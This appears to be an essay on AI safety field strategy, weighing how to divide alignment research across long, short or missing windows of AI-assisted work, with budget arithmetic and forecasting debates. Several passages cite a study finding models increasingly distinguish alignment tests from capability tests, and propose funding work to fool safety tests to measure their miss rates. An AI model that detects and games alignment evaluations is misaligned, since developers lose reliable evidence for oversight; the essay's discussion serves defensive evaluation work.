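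Recruiting experienced managers and engineers could bring in judgement faster than training beginners, but the field isn't easy for them to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes thirteen professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, who called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

Trained people can also move to work that shortens the window. The critic of MATS pointed out that some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs for machine-learning researchers are at the companies creating the risk. But about 80% of MATS alumni work directly in AI safety or security.

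### Access and authority

A researcher with excellent judgement can help with a dangerous system only if its developer lets them examine it and someone with power acts on what they find. This matters especially if there is no window for automating alignment work, because there may be no time to negotiate access or persuade a company's leaders.

Good research can go unused even without such time pressure. Kairos and Constellation believe there are already more good technical and policy ideas ready to use than AI companies and governments have the coordination and political will to adopt. If they are right, training more people to produce ideas won't help much unless some of those people also gain the authority to carry the ideas out.

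Researchers can also lose access they already have. Someone who leaves an AI company keeps their skills but can no longer use them on its unreleased models. They could work for an outside evaluator, but evaluators need the company's permission to study those models too. Companies could make that access more dependable by agreeing in advance who may examine a new system, what they may report and who can stop its use.

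## How far to tilt the whole portfolio

Advice that is good for one more researcher can be bad for the whole field. A researcher choosing a project can take everyone else's work as given and ask what one more person would add. The concentration argument favors preparing for a missing window mainly because such work is scarce. One more person doing it would barely change that, but if five hundred people took it up, it would no longer be scarce and the main reason to do it would be gone.

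Ord worked out a rule for dividing effort across a field, assuming logarithmic returns. If there is a 50% chance that AI will supersede work on a topic, the topic should get half as much work as an equally important one that AI won't supersede. If the chance is 90%, it should get a tenth as much, so a field of 110 people with only those two topics would put 10 on it and 100 on the other.

Ord was responding to the strategy researchers who wanted only a minimal investment in questions that can wait. He thought his rule called for more, but noted that he had assumed AI help would be either overwhelming or absent, which might affect the result. The rule also sets only relative amounts, so if every topic in alignment had a 50% chance of losing its value, the division of work within alignment wouldn't change.

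A single researcher who accepts these estimates may still be right to ignore the second topic, because a tenfold discount is hard to overcome. But if everyone else ignores it too, the first person to work on it could be very valuable.

People also differ in which worlds they can help with. Someone at a leading AI company can act within weeks, while a school pupil can't do much about a system that arrives next year. They should prepare for different futures even if they agree on all the probabilities. Forethought gives similar examples for organisations. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AI research becomes automated soon, while a strong AI safety community in China matters more if that happens later, because it would take a long time to build.

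### A budget for three kinds of work

Suppose a field divides its budget among three bundles of work, each useful in only one kind of world. Each bundle's weight is how much the overall chance of success rises when spending on it doubles. The weight accounts for how likely that world is and how likely AI is to supersede the work. In this invented example, the weights are 0.1 for the long-window bundle, 0.2 for the short-window bundle and 0.7 for the no-window bundle.

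With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar for a bundle is worth the bundle's weight divided by the amount already spent on it. If an extra dollar is worth more in one bundle than in another, moving money to the first raises the total return. The best split makes an extra dollar worth the same in all three bundles, which happens when the budget shares equal the weights of 10%, 20% and 70%.

Now suppose the field tilts almost completely and spends 1%, 1% and 98%. The loss, compared with the best split, is

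0.1 × ln(10/1) + 0.2 × ln(20/1) + 0.7 × ln(70/98) = 0.230 + 0.599 − 0.236 = 0.594

Because the weights add up to 1, cutting the budget to a fraction f of its size and dividing what is left optimally loses −ln f. The full tilt loses 0.594, which corresponds to f = 0.55, so it does as much harm as losing about 45% of the budget.

| Long / short / no window | Same harm as losing this much of the budget |
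|---|---|
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 0% |
| 5% / 10% / 85% | 7% |
| 1% / 1% / 98% | 45% |
| A third each | 26% |
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 69% |

A strong tilt is right in this example, but it doesn't have to be exact. Halving both of the smaller bundles loses only 7%, and most of the harm from tilting too far comes from cutting them almost to nothing. Ignoring the argument for tilting can be worse than tilting too far. Giving 70% to the long-window bundle would do as much harm as losing over two thirds of the field's budget.

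Where the next researcher would do the most good depends on how the field's budget is already split. If each bundle has a third of the budget, one more person does 3.5 times as much good on the no-window bundle as on the short-window one. After the full tilt, one more person does 28 times as much good on the short-window bundle as on the no-window one.

The formula exaggerates the harm of spending almost nothing on a bundle, because it makes spending nothing infinitely bad. Real fields already have some earlier work. If that work amounts to a tenth of the new budget in each bundle, the full tilt does only as much harm as losing about 9%.

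### When work helps in more than one world

The result changes even more if the bundles overlap. Suppose work designed for the no-window world does a tenth as much good in the other two worlds as work designed for them. The best split is then about 1%, 11% and 88%, and the full tilt costs about 4% of the budget instead of 45%. If the no-window work does at least a fifth as much good in the other worlds, the field should spend everything on it.

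Many projects can easily reach a tenth or a fifth. One person who replied to Ord's advice on timelines expected work aimed at an early arrival of AI to carry over pretty well to a later one, and thought work aimed at a later arrival would carry over less well to an early one. If the same is true of windows, a heavy tilt is much safer than the first version of the example suggests.

But the average overlap can hide gaps. A field that prepares only for a missing window will produce plenty of tests, such as audits, that also help in a long one, but it probably won't produce methods for supervising huge amounts of AI research. Those methods need some funding of their own, however useful the rest of the portfolio is.

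There is also a good case for general-purpose work. Spending the whole budget on projects that are equally useful in all three worlds beats the best split among specialised projects, even if the general projects do only half as much good in each world as projects designed for it.

### How the field divides its effort now

Nobody seems to have counted how much alignment work is aimed at each kind of world. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* separates technical from non-technical staff, but a person working on interpretability might be preparing for a long, short or missing window.

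People who know the field well disagree about how well it hedges against AI arriving early. Ord thinks professionals working on AI risk already hedge strongly against an early arrival, and may even be betting on one, though he admits it is hard to know the full range of work. Someone who replied to him thought the hedging was poor. They thought too many people try to solve alignment and too few try to delay dangerous AI, and that researchers on other problems hardly ever ask how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

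Published papers give a rough idea of which subjects get attention. One count, which used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, found 2,328 papers on AI safety at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. About 28% were on interpretability, 20% on alignment training, 7% on scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people can't easily check) and 1% on agent foundations.

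If scalable oversight stands in for the long-window bundle, its 7% share of the papers is close to the 10% in the example, and there is little sign of a full tilt. This is weak evidence, because conference papers leave out much of the work that companies do internally or that researchers publish on forums. Only about a quarter of the papers had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder, so most may come from researchers who have never considered the question.

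### What a full tilt could cost

Serial research is hard to speed up later by adding AI labour, and political ideas can also take a long time to gain ground. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, said in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that an idea like a US-China treaty to slow down AI takes years to become familiar enough for leaders to consider.

A field that drops slow work for two years can't get those years back by hiring more people. But slow work often needs continuity more than a large staff. Six people, or 1% of a technical field of about 600, could keep a line of theory going. The risk of losing those years is therefore a good reason not to abandon slow projects completely, but not to give them a large share of the budget.

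Unprepared overseers could also waste much of a long window. Cotra expects large organisations to struggle with sudden changes. At the foundation where she worked when she gave the interview, a junior employee's grant proposal might pass through two to four layers of approval, and she doubted that this process would suit a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. The foundation's leaders might also hesitate for fear of spending too early and having nothing to show for it.

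The loss could be large even if a long window leaves room for error. In the first three-world example, where each doubling of research adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, losing a third of the AI labour in the long-window world would lower the overall chance by about 2.9 points. Raising the no-window bundle's share of human work from 70% to 98% would add about 1 point, if only that bundle counted in the no-window world. So the full tilt would do more harm than good if it caused enough delay to lose that much AI labour.

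However, a small group could do most of the preparation. It could agree in advance who may approve spending, which tests an AI researcher has to pass and what the AI should work on first. A five-year window also leaves time to recover from a slow start, since four months of confusion would use only about 7% of it.

People in a hurry may produce tests that give false assurance. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from tests of ability. Human research done to a tight deadline can contain errors that nobody notices, as automated research can.

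Whether a weak test is worse than no test depends on what the developer would do without it. Suppose a reckless developer would release a dangerous model 80% of the time without a test. With a test, it always releases the model after a clean result and never after a bad one. A test that catches half of all dangerous models then cuts the chance of release from 80% to 50%, while one that catches fewer than a fifth raises it. A cautious developer might release the model only 20% of the time without a test, so the test would have to catch more than 80% of dangerous models to lower that chance.

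Hurried work is therefore most likely to backfire at the most careful companies. The remedy is to spend part of the no-window budget trying to fool the tests and to publish how often this succeeds. A developer who knows that a test misses half of dangerous models has much less reason to relax after a clean result.

Planning for a missing window could also make one more likely. Cotra thinks the companies' plan is most likely to fail because they won't move enough AI labour from capabilities to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 to safety. If the people who care most about alignment assume that AI help won't arrive, fewer of them will press companies to provide it. Some critics also accuse companies of using the prospect of early AI as an excuse to race for the lead.

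But the field can prepare for a missing window and still try to open one. Evidence of danger, for example, is useful without a window and can also help lengthen one. The field can treat work on opening and lengthening the window as a fourth bundle with its own budget, so that nobody assumes the other three cover it.

### If everyone shares one forecast

The budget example assumes that the field knows the right weights, which it doesn't. Suppose half the field accepts the weights above, and the other half believes they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the long, short and missing windows. If each half spends according to its own belief, the overall split is 30%, 25% and 45%. Whichever half is right, this does about as much harm as losing 14% of the budget. If everyone adopts one view, there is no harm if that view is right, but if the other view is right, the harm is equivalent to losing nearly half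 the budget.

Disagreement therefore works as insurance, and people at the centre of the field seem to disagree less than outsiders do. In February 2026, before an invitation-only meeting on existential risk, 59 attendees gave the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of being able to do over 90% of jobs. The middle half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. When a much larger group of AI researchers answered similar questions in 2023, the middle half ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. One critic of the meeting's survey complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their shared views and had given them influential essays to read beforehand.

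The narrower range may partly reflect better information, since the 2023 answers are old and progress since then has made the earlier dates look more likely. The questions also differed somewhat, and both were about dates rather than windows. Still, attendees who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards putting in less. If the field came to agree on one date, its spending would probably converge too.

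Organisations would do better to act on their own estimates than to adopt the average or invent disagreements for the sake of insurance. They should also remember how uncertain individual forecasters are. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AI to arrive early, but the forecast of his that Ord cites gives a 10% chance that AI won't match top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks until after 2050.

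A forecast that fails in public can also damage the field's credibility. Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because many people took the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. If the public decides the warnings were wrong, governments may ignore the people who gave them when a dangerous system does arrive. The field would face a similar problem if it loudly prepared for a missing window and AIs then did excellent research for several years.

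Much of this damage comes from predicting a single outcome. Wiblin reports that Ord's median date for AI able to take over the world is 2038, but that Ord can't rule out its arrival within nine months. Someone who gives both the median and the early possibility has less to retract if 2027 passes without such an AI.

Forecasters can also lose credibility by underestimating progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff hadn't expected the large acceleration they found at Anthropic. Greenblatt had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. Concern for the field's reputation is therefore a reason to publish probabilities, but it doesn't favour either kind of world.

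### Whether the field can switch later

Supporters of a full tilt can answer many of these worries with the option-value argument that most long-window work can wait until a long window opens. The argument holds only if people find out in time that the window has opened.

If a company sees that it is discovering insights faster than before, Cotra considers that a "very late but also very clear signal". The company would see it first, and outsiders might have to wait. OpenAI, for instance, published its loss record about nine months after the sharp change recorded in it, and Kaplan notes that companies rarely share such data at all.

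Suppose outsiders learned that a window had opened nine months after it did, a similar delay, and needed three more months to change their projects. They would miss a one-year window completely, but they could still use four fifths of a five-year one. Switching later therefore works well if the main worry is missing a long window, but poorly for any work that a short window needs.

People may disagree about what the evidence means even when it is public. METR says that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. METR's findings in November suggested otherwise.

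The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024. Progress on OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time the company introduced models that reason before they answer. Progress on Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company had a single jump, so Anthropic's may have come from the same improvement in training, made later. gw similarly explains OpenAI's loss record as a backlog of human research arriving all at once.

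A single jump is less worrying than AI that keeps speeding up its own development. The two look much the same at first, and we can tell them apart only when progress speeds up again or fails to. By then, a short window might be over.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate how long a task AI can handle in real work. When the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. If he is right, AI that can do research without help is further away than the benchmarks suggest. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that these capabilities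 are getting harder to measure.

Companies could make the signs easier to see. Cotra wants them to publish test results on a fixed schedule instead of only when they release a product. She also wants to know how much of their human and AI labour goes to safety and how much to capabilities. Companies have reasons to resist, because signs of fast progress attract imitators, while slow progress embarrasses them in front of investors. Cotra still prefers public reports to confidential ones for a government agency, since even 50 officials might struggle to interpret the evidence quickly and persuade everyone else to act.

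Money is easier to redirect than people, but only if someone will sell what the funder wants to buy. In a long window, a foundation might want to spend most of its money on AI systems that do research when companies were keeping their best models to themselves or the price of computing power had risen sharply. Cotra suggests that funders could hedge by holding shares in chip makers, or by owning chips that they rent out until they need them. They would still need an agreement with an AI company to run its latest models on those chips, which would be much easier to negotiate before the window opened.
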